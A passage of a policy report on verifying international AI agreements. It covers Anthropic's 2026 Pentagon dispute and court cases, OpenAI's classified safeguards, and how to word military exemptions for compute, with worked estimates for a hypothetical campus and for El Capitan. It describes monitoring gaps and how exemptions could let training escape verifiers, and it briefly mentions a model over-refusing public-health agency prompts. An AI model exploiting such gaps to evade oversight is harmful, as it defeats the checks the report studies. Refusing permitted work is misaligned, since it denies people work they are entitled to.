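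The disagreement was therefore largely about whether existing law is a strong enough limit. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of the Pentagon's approach, wrote that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons, and that it regularly buys commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data (Warren 2026). If she is right about these gaps in the law, "all lawful purposes" permits much of what Anthropic wanted to rule out. The phrase does have one advantage for an international agreement, because if Congress wrote a treaty's limits into American law, they would apply to every contract with an "all lawful purposes" clause without renegotiation.

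Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Hegseth's, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation, which he made formal on March 3. Within days the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

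### The two court cases

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each in a different court. The results conflict.

The California case concerned a 2010 procurement law that defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk.

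The Washington case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has a broader definition. The appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The split left Anthropic unable to take new defence contracts but free to keep working for agencies outside the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that good intentions are no defence. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" as requiring deliberate subversion. She warned that Anthropic's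 replacement would face the same threat if it refused the Pentagon's terms.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has a record of reversing rulings that favoured the executive. The case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the designation under the 2018 law still stands.

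The litigation also settled whether Anthropic could access or control a deployed model, a question that matters a great deal for monitoring. Michael had argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is deployed, and the government dropped the claim that the company had a back door. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

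The Washington majority instead based its conclusion on upgrades. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", so the company's influence returns with every upgrade. Both courts' accounts of the technology can be true. The developer cannot control the copy in use but has a great deal of control over the next one, so the natural time for an outside check is when a new version is handed over.

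One of Michael's reasons for the designation was that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation. Press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department he had no objection to that use. The episode is still discouraging for a verifier, because a developer that has watched it happen will be slow to ask what an agency is doing with its model, let alone tell an international inspector.

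The majority's reading of the 2018 law could interfere more directly with a treaty that required developers to build in a limit against further training without permission. A company that put this limit into a classified copy of a model might count as a supply chain risk, whatever its motive. Congress would probably have to write an exception before any American developer could safely comply.

### OpenAI's safeguards and the replies to them

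OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract to cover classified networks on February 27, the day of the ban, and announced the agreement the next day. OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's. The company listed three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

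The contract nevertheless allows "all lawful purposes". Its limit on weapons applies where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the department writes its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published extract supports this only in part. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date, January 25, 2023, but has no similar wording for surveillance law or for department policy in general.

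OpenAI relies more heavily on how it deploys the model, which it provides only through the cloud and will not install on "edge" devices, such as a computer inside a drone. The company argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need the model on board. That claim seems too strong, since a weapon with a working data link could take instructions from a model in a data centre, and a model can help choose targets without steering anything. Cloud-only deployment does help a verifier, though, because it keeps the weights in a small number of data centres instead of spreading them across thousands of vehicles.

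OpenAI also says it will run and update its own safety software, including classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs), which it claims will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits. If so, it can see considerably more than Anthropic could. In an internal memo published by the news site The Information, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the department had said about it as "straight up lies". His judgment needs support from other sources, because he was writing about a rival hours after it had signed the deal his own company had refused.

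The contract papers give some grounds for doubt but do not settle the matter. According to The Intercept, the government redacted all of a section titled "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February amendment. The Google and xAI papers that The Intercept has contain no such section, but they do not include those companies' contracts for classified networks. In two other documents, the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model refused military requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision. Outsiders cannot check this because the part of the contract most likely to describe OpenAI's oversight is redacted.

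Cleared staff are the remaining safeguard. OpenAI says its engineers will work alongside the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". Under the amendment, the engineers help government staff install and use the system, and can be posted to combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each part of the world. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that such close integration casts doubt on the contractual limits. An engineer whose job is to make a system useful to a command is not well placed to police its use. These engineers may know more about how the classified model is used than anyone else at the company, but their clearances bar them from telling a foreign inspector.

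On March 2 OpenAI added that the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would not use its services without a new agreement. Microsoft's Top Secret cloud also offers OpenAI's models, however, so intelligence agencies may still be using them there. OpenAI has no access to that service, so its models may be running in two kinds of classified deployment, one that its staff can partly observe and one that they cannot observe at all.

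OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks it. But the department treated Anthropic's refusal to change its terms as a security risk, so OpenAI would have to expect a severe response if it ended the contract.

### Eight companies in May 2026

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its IL6 and IL7 networks for "lawful operational use". The agreements were with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI) and Reflection, a start-up that Nvidia backs. Oracle joined a few hours later.

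The announcement made the change look more complete than it was. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies were under contract while others were still settling the details. The department gave no sums or start dates, and DefenseScoop could not establish which companies had authorisation to operate on the classified networks. Warren noted that Reflection, one of the eight, had not yet released any model to the public.

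The list also mixes different kinds of business. It includes all four hyperscalers, two of which (Google and Amazon) also develop frontier models, and Nvidia, which makes the chips. Michael said he also wanted "open source" models, which he called a new effort for the department. If a model's weights are free to download, an agency can copy them onto a classified network without telling the developer, who then has nothing to report.

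Congress has also had trouble learning the terms. Warren wrote that the department had given legislators no details beyond the "lawful operational use" standard, and she asked for the full text of all eight agreements. In October a bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill that would require new reporting on the frontier models the military uses, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026). Such reports could help a future verifier. But a government that has withheld these contracts from its own legislature is unlikely to show them to a foreign inspector unless a treaty requires it.

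### Who holds the model and who can see its use

A developer that supplies a classified network keeps its original weights and hands over a copy. Anthropic's role ended when it gave the model to the department or to a prime contractor. The copy was then in someone else's data centre, and Anthropic could neither recall it nor switch it off. A developer in this position can show a verifier exactly which file it delivered, but not what the recipient did with the file afterwards, including whether anyone trained it further.

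The table compares the arrangements with enough public detail to describe.

| Deployment | Who runs the servers | Version of the model | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude through Palantir and other partners | Cloud providers and partner platforms | Claude Gov, made for national security users | No prompts or risk scores |
| OpenAI's February 2026 agreement | A cloud that OpenAI's announcement does not name | A safety-trained model with OpenAI's own screening software | Enough to check its limits, according to OpenAI; the contract's oversight section is secret |
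| OpenAI models on Microsoft's Top Secret cloud | Microsoft | Numbered GPT models, which customers can fine-tune | No prompts, outputs or training data |
| Gemini on Google's air-gapped product | The agency that uses it | Gemini Pro and Flash, without version numbers | Not public; the agency can keep the logs |

A verifier would have been wrong to test the commercial Claude and apply the results to Claude Gov, the classified version, which came with fewer restrictions and weaker monitoring. In 2025 the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The commercial service can also detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's monitoring software only records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot stop anything, and Anthropic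 cannot read the scores.

These scores mean that at least one classified deployment already recorded how risky its use was, prompt by prompt, and that the customer kept the record. An agreement could require an agency to keep such records, though the two sides might still have to argue over who could read them.

Developers sometimes learn from people how their models are used, but what they learn this way is incomplete. Anthropic asked a contractor about the Maduro operation, and as far as the public record shows, no technical monitoring had prompted the question. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Claude had been used in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. A verifier who interviewed developers about classified use might often get the same answer, and it might well be true.

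The approval process is the most promising place for a check. Before the department puts a new Claude model into service, its own staff and the cloud provider test the model's security and behaviour, comparing its responses with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. Each upgrade therefore leaves the government with a dated file and a set of results, which a treaty could require it to keep.

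### Why naming the model is not enough

If the United States had filed an annual declaration of its main frontier model on military classified networks on January 1, 2026, the declaration would have been almost entirely wrong before the next one was due. It would have listed Claude, supplied by Anthropic through Palantir on Amazon's cloud. By the end of February, the president had ordered Claude's removal, and xAI and OpenAI had agreed to supply classified networks. By May, there were eight approved suppliers. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, that everything on Maven had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

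A declaration could also have made the opposite error. One filed in March that omitted Claude because of the president's order would have been false for at least six months. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported that month that US Central Command was using Claude in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. In the spring the NSA was reportedly using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Michael gave his 90% figure about a week after the department's own 180-day deadline, without saying whether it referred to users, programs or computing. Officials with full access and a direct order took more than half a year to remove one supplier, so a verifier should expect the official list and the actual networks to differ for long periods.

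Suppliers' names change, as their products do. Grok's supplier was named as xAI in the July 2025 awards, SpaceX in the May 2026 announcement, and "Starshield AI" when Grok joined GenAI.mil that August. A model can also change while its name stays the same. Google's IL6 list omits version numbers, so an agency could install a much more capable Gemini Pro and the list would still be accurate.

This turnover is now deliberate policy. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, because the leading developer changes "every month", and "maybe every week". Military staff have good reason to want the newest model, so it would be hard to win support for an agreement that delayed their access to it.

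A declaration would stay accurate longer if it identified each model by its file of weights instead of its product name. The operator could compute a fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if even one number in the file does, and report it with the developer, the training compute and the date the file arrived. Any update or fine-tuning that changed the weights would produce a new fingerprint, even if the product name stayed the same. The operator would then have to report changes within days instead of once a year. An intelligence agency would probably object that the timing of its updates reveals something about its operations, but a short delay before each report might meet that objection. The number of chips in each classified region changes far more slowly than the models do, so a verifier could rely on an annual count of the chips.

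## Choosing where the military exemption begins and ends

A monitoring agreement has to define which computing its military exemption covers, and small differences in wording can greatly change how many chips the verifier is unable to monitor. Drafters could define the exemption by who owns the chips, which site or cloud region holds them, a list of individual chips, the job a chip is doing, or the model it is running. They could also exempt nothing and change how inspectors check military computing.

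An invented campus shows how much depends on the choice. One hyperscaler owns and runs it behind a single fence, with a single connection to the power grid. It draws 300 megawatts and holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Of these, 220,000 serve commercial customers, 40,000 do unclassified government work, and 40,000 make up a Secret region in a building of its own. At 40% utilisation, the Secret region could perform $10^{26}$ operations in ten weeks:

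$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{4} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 72\ \text{days}$$

The whole campus could do it in under ten days.

### Seven options on one campus

The last column of the table gives the most that the hidden chips could do in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

| Boundary | What the verifier can monitor | What stays hidden | Hidden capacity (operations) |
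|---|---|---|---|
| Government ownership | The whole campus | Nothing, unless the government buys chips | 0 |
| Site, at the campus fence | Nothing inside the fence | All 300,000 chips | $9.3 \times 10^{26}$ |
| Site, at the Secret building | 260,000 chips | 40,000 chips | $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ |
| Cloud region | 260,000 chips | The Secret region | $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ |
| Listed chips | 260,000 chips, plus the number and type of the rest | What the 40,000 listed chips do | $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ |
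| Workload | Every job without a military label | Labelled jobs, on any chip | Up to $9.3 \times 10^{26}$ |
| Model | Every job that involves no exempt model | Training and use of exempt models, on any chip | Up to $9.3 \times 10^{26}$ |
| No exemption | The whole campus | Nothing at declared sites | 0 |

An exemption for government-owned computing would cover none of the chips in this case, because the hyperscaler owns them all. But the government could make the Secret region's chips exempt by buying them and leaving them in place, with the same company's staff running them. The clause would need to define ownership by more than who bought the chips.

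Exempting whole sites is the easiest option to abuse. If the exemption covers the entire campus, 260,000 other chips escape monitoring along with the 40,000 secret ones, and a state could exempt any commercial campus by opening one small classified room there. Exempting only the Secret building avoids this, but the verifier must then be sure that the rest of the campus contains only what the operator declared. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, warns that an operator could keep chips in secret rooms at a declared data centre, or in areas that supposedly hold none. Baker proposes that inspectors check each building against its declared design and watch the exits for undeclared equipment. At an exempt building, they could watch only the outer doors.

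The cloud region is a more natural unit for the companies, which already run their classified regions separately. The line would fall between IL5, which covers unclassified data, and IL6, which covers Secret data. The weakness of this approach is that the government claiming the exemption also grants the security approvals. If officials approved the unclassified government halls for Secret data, the number of exempt chips would double to 80,000, even though no chips had moved.

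A list of exempt chips would make that kind of growth visible. The state would give the verifier the type and serial number of each of the 40,000 chips and would have to amend the list to add more. The limit would have to be in H100-equivalents, because an operator who replaced every chip with one four times as fast would quadruple the region's capacity without changing the count. The list would also need a rule for broken chips. An agency is unlikely to let hardware that has processed secrets leave the building, so an operator could report working chips as scrap to make room for new ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, counts a broken chip as a working one until the treaty's technical body certifies its destruction. The same rule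 would suit an exempt list.

Exempting workloads would fit how companies use their hardware, since the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). But the verifier would have to take the operator's word for which jobs were military, because checking would expose the work the exemption is meant to keep secret. A quota would limit abuse but not end it. Even if the state could exempt only 5% of the campus's chip time, that would allow about $4.7 \times 10^{25}$ operations in 90 days, more than four times the EU's threshold.

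An exemption for particular models, such as the military version of a commercial model, would presumably also cover their training, which could take place on the 220,000 commercial chips. The developer could then sell a civilian model built from the same weights. A more useful rule would let an agency run a model in secret only if the verifier had monitored its training. The verifier would know which models went into the Secret region but not what analysts asked the models. Because the agency could make a model more capable through reinforcement learning, the rule would also need to limit further training, and someone would have to check compliance inside the region.

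With no exemption, the risk shifts towards abuse by the verifier. Daley points out that the records a monitor would need to check a training limit could also reveal how quickly a state can mobilise computing and which facilities support national security work. A government that feared this might keep its military chips at an undeclared site, where a verifier would know less about them than if they were in an openly exempt building.

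### The wording of existing exemptions

The European Union's AI Act defines its military exemption by purpose. *Article 2*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy, excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as people sell or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity" involved. A hyperscaler working for an army therefore gets the same exclusion as the army itself.

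Under Recital 24 in the Act's preamble, reprinted by the data protection firm DATUREX, a system sold for civilian purposes also falls outside the Act when someone uses it for military, defence or national security purposes. This seems to conflict with the word "exclusively", which suggests that shared products stay inside the Act. If the campus were in Europe, the recital would exempt a chatbot in its commercial halls when a defence ministry used it, but not when a bank did.

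The EU's lawmakers excluded military AI from the AI Act because, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for it. A treaty could fill the gap they left. EU law also limits the exclusion. Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, on the legal site Verfassungsblog, notes that when a government places duties on private companies for national security, in a field that EU law touches, the EU's Court of Justice can review those duties. It adds that national security is hard to separate in practice from public security, the ordinary business of the police.

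The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, used looser wording in its AI convention, dated September 5, 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). A party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". A separate sentence covers defence: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

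"Related to" covers far more than "exclusively for". On the campus, it would include the Secret region, any of the 40,000 unclassified government chips that serve defence bodies, and arguably a weapons maker's jobs in the commercial halls. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security clause a "blanket exemption". SecurityWeek objects that in a tense period a government can describe almost anything as a matter of national security. The European Commission's *COM(2025)265* (2025) is more favourable, explaining that the defence exclusion follows from the Council of Europe's own statute and that exempt national security work must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. These conditions may protect citizens from their own government, but they don't provide anything a foreign verifier could inspect.

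The United States based its nuclear exclusion on what inspectors would gain access to. An additional protocol gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more information and access to more places than a basic safeguards agreement does. Article 1 of the American protocol excludes cases where applying it would give the agency access to "activities with direct national security significance to the United States", or to "locations or information associated with such activities". The American government decides for itself what qualifies. The model protocol for states without nuclear weapons contains no such exclusion, so the exclusion reflects the privileged position of a nuclear power.

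For a shared campus, the reference to associated locations and information would cause the most trouble. It could cover the power meter that serves both the Secret region and the commercial halls, the delivery records for chips, and the staff rota. Excluding these might also deprive a verifier of the evidence needed to check the civilian part of the campus. The American protocol also provides for managed access, inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets, so exclusion need not be the only safeguard for secret work.

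The safeguards rules for submarine fuel offer a much narrower model. The IAEA document INFCIRC/153 is the template for safeguards agreements with states that have given up nuclear weapons. Paragraph 14 lets such a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for a "non-proscribed military activity", which in practice means naval reactors. The state must promise not to make weapons from the material while it is exempt, and must keep the IAEA informed of "the total quantity and composition" of the exempt material.

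The two sides then agree, as far as possible, on "the period or circumstances during which safeguards will not be applied", and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency has a say in timing and reporting, but its agreement "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". No state had used this kind of clause before Brazil and Australia opened talks with the agency about submarines in the 2020s, so there is little experience of how it works.

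An equivalent clause for AI would have the United States report the number and type of chips in the Secret region, promise not to do prohibited training there, and agree on when the chips would come back under monitoring. This promise would be harder to rely on than the nuclear one, because an operator can switch a chip from answering questions to training by loading different software, while a state that wanted a weapon from submarine fuel would first have to divert and process the fuel.

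The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts no military site. Under Article IX, a party may request "an on-site challenge inspection of any facility or location in the territory" of another party, or in any other place under that party's "jurisdiction or control". Armed forces may still keep small amounts of toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, such as testing protective equipment. The convention therefore has separate rules for what a military may do and where inspectors may go. An AI treaty could likewise allow secret military use of AI and still let inspectors into the buildings where it runs. How well this would work at a very sensitive site is uncertain, because no party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

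### What AI treaty proposals do with military chips

Researchers who write about verifying AI agreements have mostly tried to limit the problem by keeping facilities separate. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend against placing AI data centres with sensitive military facilities, because inspectors who come to count chips might learn other secrets. They also recommend against mixing AI chips with other computing. If a power-hungry scientific simulation runs in the same data centre, for example, a verifier can no longer infer much about AI from the building's electricity use. They rate both measures as highly feasible within one to two years.

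Nuclear arms control offers a precedent. The 1991 START I treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from keeping intercontinental missiles at space-launch sites. Scher and colleagues note that this made monitoring easier.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) gives the same advice and a more specific reason for it. Inspectors learn very little by walking past racks of AI chips, but they can learn a lot from a glimpse of an advanced weapon. This suggests that a visit to count the chips in a Secret region need not be as damaging as a visit to a missile plant, provided that the region is not inside such a plant.

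The proposals mainly concern AI data centres on or near military sites, but their reasoning also applies to the campus, which has the opposite problem of a secret building on a commercial site. If the 40,000 secret chips were moved elsewhere, inspectors could visit the campus freely, and its power meter would measure only monitored computing. The new site would draw about 40 megawatts, enough for satellites to find it, so the agency would have to accept that rivals knew its location. One to two years seems optimistic for relocating an air-gapped region that agencies use every day, but separation costs much less before construction. Amazon's planned 1.3 gigawatts of government capacity is an obvious place to apply it, because it covers both classified and unclassified regions.

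Separating military from civilian computing leaves open which rules apply to the military side. The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, which covers military chips in several articles. Article V requires each party to keep every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility that inspectors can visit, with no exception for armed forces or intelligence agencies. Companies may keep owning their chips, and large data centres may stay where they are, so the campus could keep operating. But the state would have to register all 300,000 of the campus's chips by location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days.

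Article VII, on how chips are used, provides for "differentiated verification approaches" that take account of a facility's sensitivity for national security. A military data centre might have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that armed forces may want no monitoring at all, but hold that someone must still verify that nothing dangerous is happening. They also concede that different rules for different sites could make the treaty look unfair.

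The draft therefore offers military sites less intrusive methods but no exemption. Another paragraph of Article VII requires the operator to switch off a group of chips if the available methods cannot provide enough assurance about them. A government that rejected every workable check on its Secret region would lose the use of all 40,000 chips.

The draft limits training by governments as well as companies. It bans training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, requires approval for those above $10^{22}$, and counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training. The Secret region could reach the lower limit in about ten minutes and the upper one in 17 hours. For a run between the two, inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical staff would also have supervised access to the code and training data, and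 the commentary mentions classified data among the material that this supervision should protect. An American agency that wanted to fine-tune a model on its intelligence reports could therefore need China's permission, and vice versa. Neither government seems likely to agree to that unless it is already convinced that the alternative is catastrophe, which is the situation Scher and colleagues have in mind.

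The draft is more lenient towards undeclared sites. A challenge inspection requires consensus on the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. Although the draft has no military exemption, each of these two leading AI powers could therefore block a search for hidden military chips on its own territory.

Size thresholds can also create exemptions without mentioning the military. The 16-chip limit would leave out the computer inside a typical drone or vehicle. This is probably sensible, since Harack and colleagues conclude that rules on AI-enabled weapons would be verifiable only to a limited degree even after five years of serious effort. A higher threshold could leave out much more. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an international agency that would inspect only the largest clusters. If "largest"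 meant more than 100,000 chips in one building or network, inspectors could enter the commercial halls but not the Secret region.

Belfield's proposal does not otherwise favour military users. Under its statute, the IAEA must ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance does not "further any military purpose". Belfield adapts this sentence for AI by replacing the military purpose with development or deployment in "an unsafe or insecure manner", so the test is how dangerous the work is, regardless of who does it.

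Harack and colleagues are more willing to begin with exemptions. A state could ask to shield a small number of workloads or sites from some kinds of scrutiny, and the parties could reduce that number over time. They also suggest that an agreement could delay checks on how a state uses its models until the records are less sensitive. Other states could use the size and frequency of the exemptions to estimate how much of a country's computing went to military AI. A verifier would welcome that information, but an intelligence agency might see it as a reason to refuse the agreement.

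### How much to exempt

An agreement may be possible only if the exemption is broad. Exempting all government work on the campus would still leave 220,000 chips under monitoring, including those most likely to train the next commercial frontier model. Daley describes a similar choice over nuclear tests in 1963. The Soviet Union had offered three on-site inspections a year, the United States wanted seven, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which needed intrusive inspection to verify, but it stopped both countries from testing in the atmosphere.

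The main reply to this argument is that both countries then moved their tests underground and continued them for decades. An exemption for government computing would create the same incentive to move training there, and the 80,000 government chips on this one campus could complete a $10^{26}$ run in 36 days. Any exemption would also be reciprocal. American officials who wanted to exempt every government cloud from monitoring would have to let China do the same, and the Chinese state has great power to decide which data centres count as military.

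A treaty with no exemptions would avoid both problems. A dangerous model is just as dangerous if an army trains it, and an agreement that checks every company but no military could push the riskiest work towards the most secretive institutions. But Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computing if they adopted them today, though five years of serious effort could change that. Until then, a treaty without exemptions would have to rely on intrusive inspectors or, as in the draft from Scher and colleagues, on switching chips off. Few governments would accept either for their intelligence agencies' computers.

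A narrow exemption would hide what the military does with its chips but not how many it has. The campus operator would declare the Secret building and list its 40,000 chips, and the agency would bring in only models whose training the verifier had monitored. This would protect the most sensitive material, such as analysts' questions, intelligence reports and any weights fine-tuned on them. The information disclosed would be roughly the kind that paragraph 14 requires about submarine fuel.

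A region with 40,000 chips could carry out a frontier training run, so the verifier would be relying on a promise not to do so. A cap of about 8,000 H100-equivalents would rule out a $10^{26}$-operation run within a year, but it would cut the region to a fifth of its size. Scher and Thiergart describe an alternative that limits the connections between chips. In their example, an operator divides a data centre into groups of 128 H100s and restricts the link between groups to about 1 megabit per second. That is fast enough to carry text in and out but far too slow for the groups to train a large model together. At 40% utilisation, one group could perform about $4 \times 10^{23}$ operations in 90 days, enough for fine-tuning but not for a frontier run.

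The figure is meant as an illustration, and better methods of training across slow connections could force it lower. Operators would also need a faster link from time to time to load new models. Still, a limit on cables would let an agency keep its questions and data secret while giving other states some protection against large-scale training. Someone the other side trusts would have to examine the cables inside the Secret building, so even this narrow exemption could not keep inspectors out entirely.

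On balance, the narrow exemption is the best starting point, provided it can shrink. The IAEA's early safeguards, as Belfield recounts, covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and the agency did not have its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. AI is changing too quickly for a treaty to wait that long. The drafters could make the exemption expire after five years unless every party agreed to renew it, which would give governments a deadline for developing better checks. They should write the expiry date into the original text, because a state that has spent five years moving its most valuable computing under the exemption will have little reason to give it up.

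## Confining the exemption to government-owned supercomputers

The simplest military exemption would cover only computers the state owns. A verifier would monitor every commercial data centre, including the classified regions that hyperscalers rent to the government. On the invented campus, this rule exempted none of the 300,000 chips, because the hyperscaler owned them all. In the real United States, it would exempt the supercomputers at the nuclear weapons laboratories and any computers the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies own. The laboratories publish enough about the largest machine for an outsider to work out roughly what it could train.

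### El Capitan

That machine is El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for American nuclear weapons. It cost $600 million, according to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025). It mainly simulates how nuclear weapons behave, since the United States no longer tests them by exploding them, and the laboratory uses the results in its annual assessment of the stockpile.

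El Capitan has 44,544 AMD MI300A chips and sits in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Secure Computing Facility, according to the laboratory's *Reference Systems*. TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers, recorded it drawing 29.6 megawatts during a benchmark run in November 2024. Two years later it ranked second, behind China's LineShine, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

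Even the chip count is slightly uncertain, although few classified machines have better public documentation. Lockwood's *El Capitan* gives 45,056 chips by November 2025, after the machine grew from 87 cabinets to 88. Livermore's page lists 11,520 nodes with four chips each, which would make 46,080. The gap between the lowest and highest figures is 1,536 chips, enough to perform about $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations in 90 days, or half the EU's threshold.

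Using the lowest count and the usual 40% utilisation, El Capitan would need about two months to perform $10^{26}$ operations:

$$\frac{10^{26}}{44{,}544 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} \approx 5.6 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 65\ \text{days}$$

This assumes that an MI300A performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second, like an H100, in the low-precision arithmetic that AI training uses. Livermore's published peak speed for the whole machine, $2.79 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second, is for the slower, high-precision arithmetic that simulations need. At that speed, the same run would take almost three years. A verifier who took a supercomputer's speed from the rankings could therefore underestimate its capacity for AI by a factor of 16. Estimating capacity from power use would give a smaller error. At 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, 29.6 megawatts suggests about 30,000 chips, a third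 too few.

A 65-day training run would take the whole machine away from weapons work, and the scientists who depend on it would surely object. But people outside the laboratory would not hear those objections, and half the machine could finish the same run in a little over four months.

### Venado and the machines that follow it

Venado, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, is much smaller, but it already runs a frontier developer's models. In January 2025, the laboratory agreed with OpenAI to install the company's o-series models, which reason at length before answering, and planned to move Venado to a classified network. By August, Venado was on that network and running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Venado was the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world at the time, and researchers from all the NNSA laboratories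 share it.

OpenAI trained o3 before Los Alamos installed it. Under an ownership rule, a verifier could have monitored that training in a commercial data centre and known which model went into the exempt machine. The verifier could not have seen what the laboratory did with the weights afterwards, including any further training.

Both machines did unclassified science before they moved to classified work. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025) reports that Venado spent about a year on it and that the laboratory had always intended to move the machine to the secure network afterwards. El Capitan ran a prize-winning tsunami warning system (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026) before it moved to the classified side at the end of March 2025, about two weeks later than officials had told Salem (2024). This open period would be a good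 time for inspectors to count the chips and examine the network, since neither has handled weapons data yet. The laboratory would then have to declare only later changes, such as an extra cabinet.

| Machine | Laboratory | Main AI chips | Network | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Livermore | AMD MI300A | Classified since 2025 | In use for weapons work |
| Venado | Los Alamos | Nvidia GH200 | Classified since 2025 | Shared by the NNSA laboratories |
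| Mission | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Classified only | First part, Starlight, due in late 2026; operation from 2027 |
| Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Unclassified | Operation expected from 2027 |

Mission will replace Crossroads and, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, will run only in a classified environment. HPE, which is building Mission and Vision, promises that Mission will have four times the performance of Crossroads. The laboratory expects to fully deploy the two new machines in 2027 and 2028.

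A rule based on ownership alone would exempt Vision, which the government will own, even though its work will be unclassified. Vision will be used for fundamental science, and NVIDIA describes it as a place to train models and try out ideas "before moving into higher-consequence work". The rule would also exempt Tuolumne, El Capitan's smaller, unclassified counterpart in the same data centre. An exemption should therefore require that a machine be both government-owned and classified.

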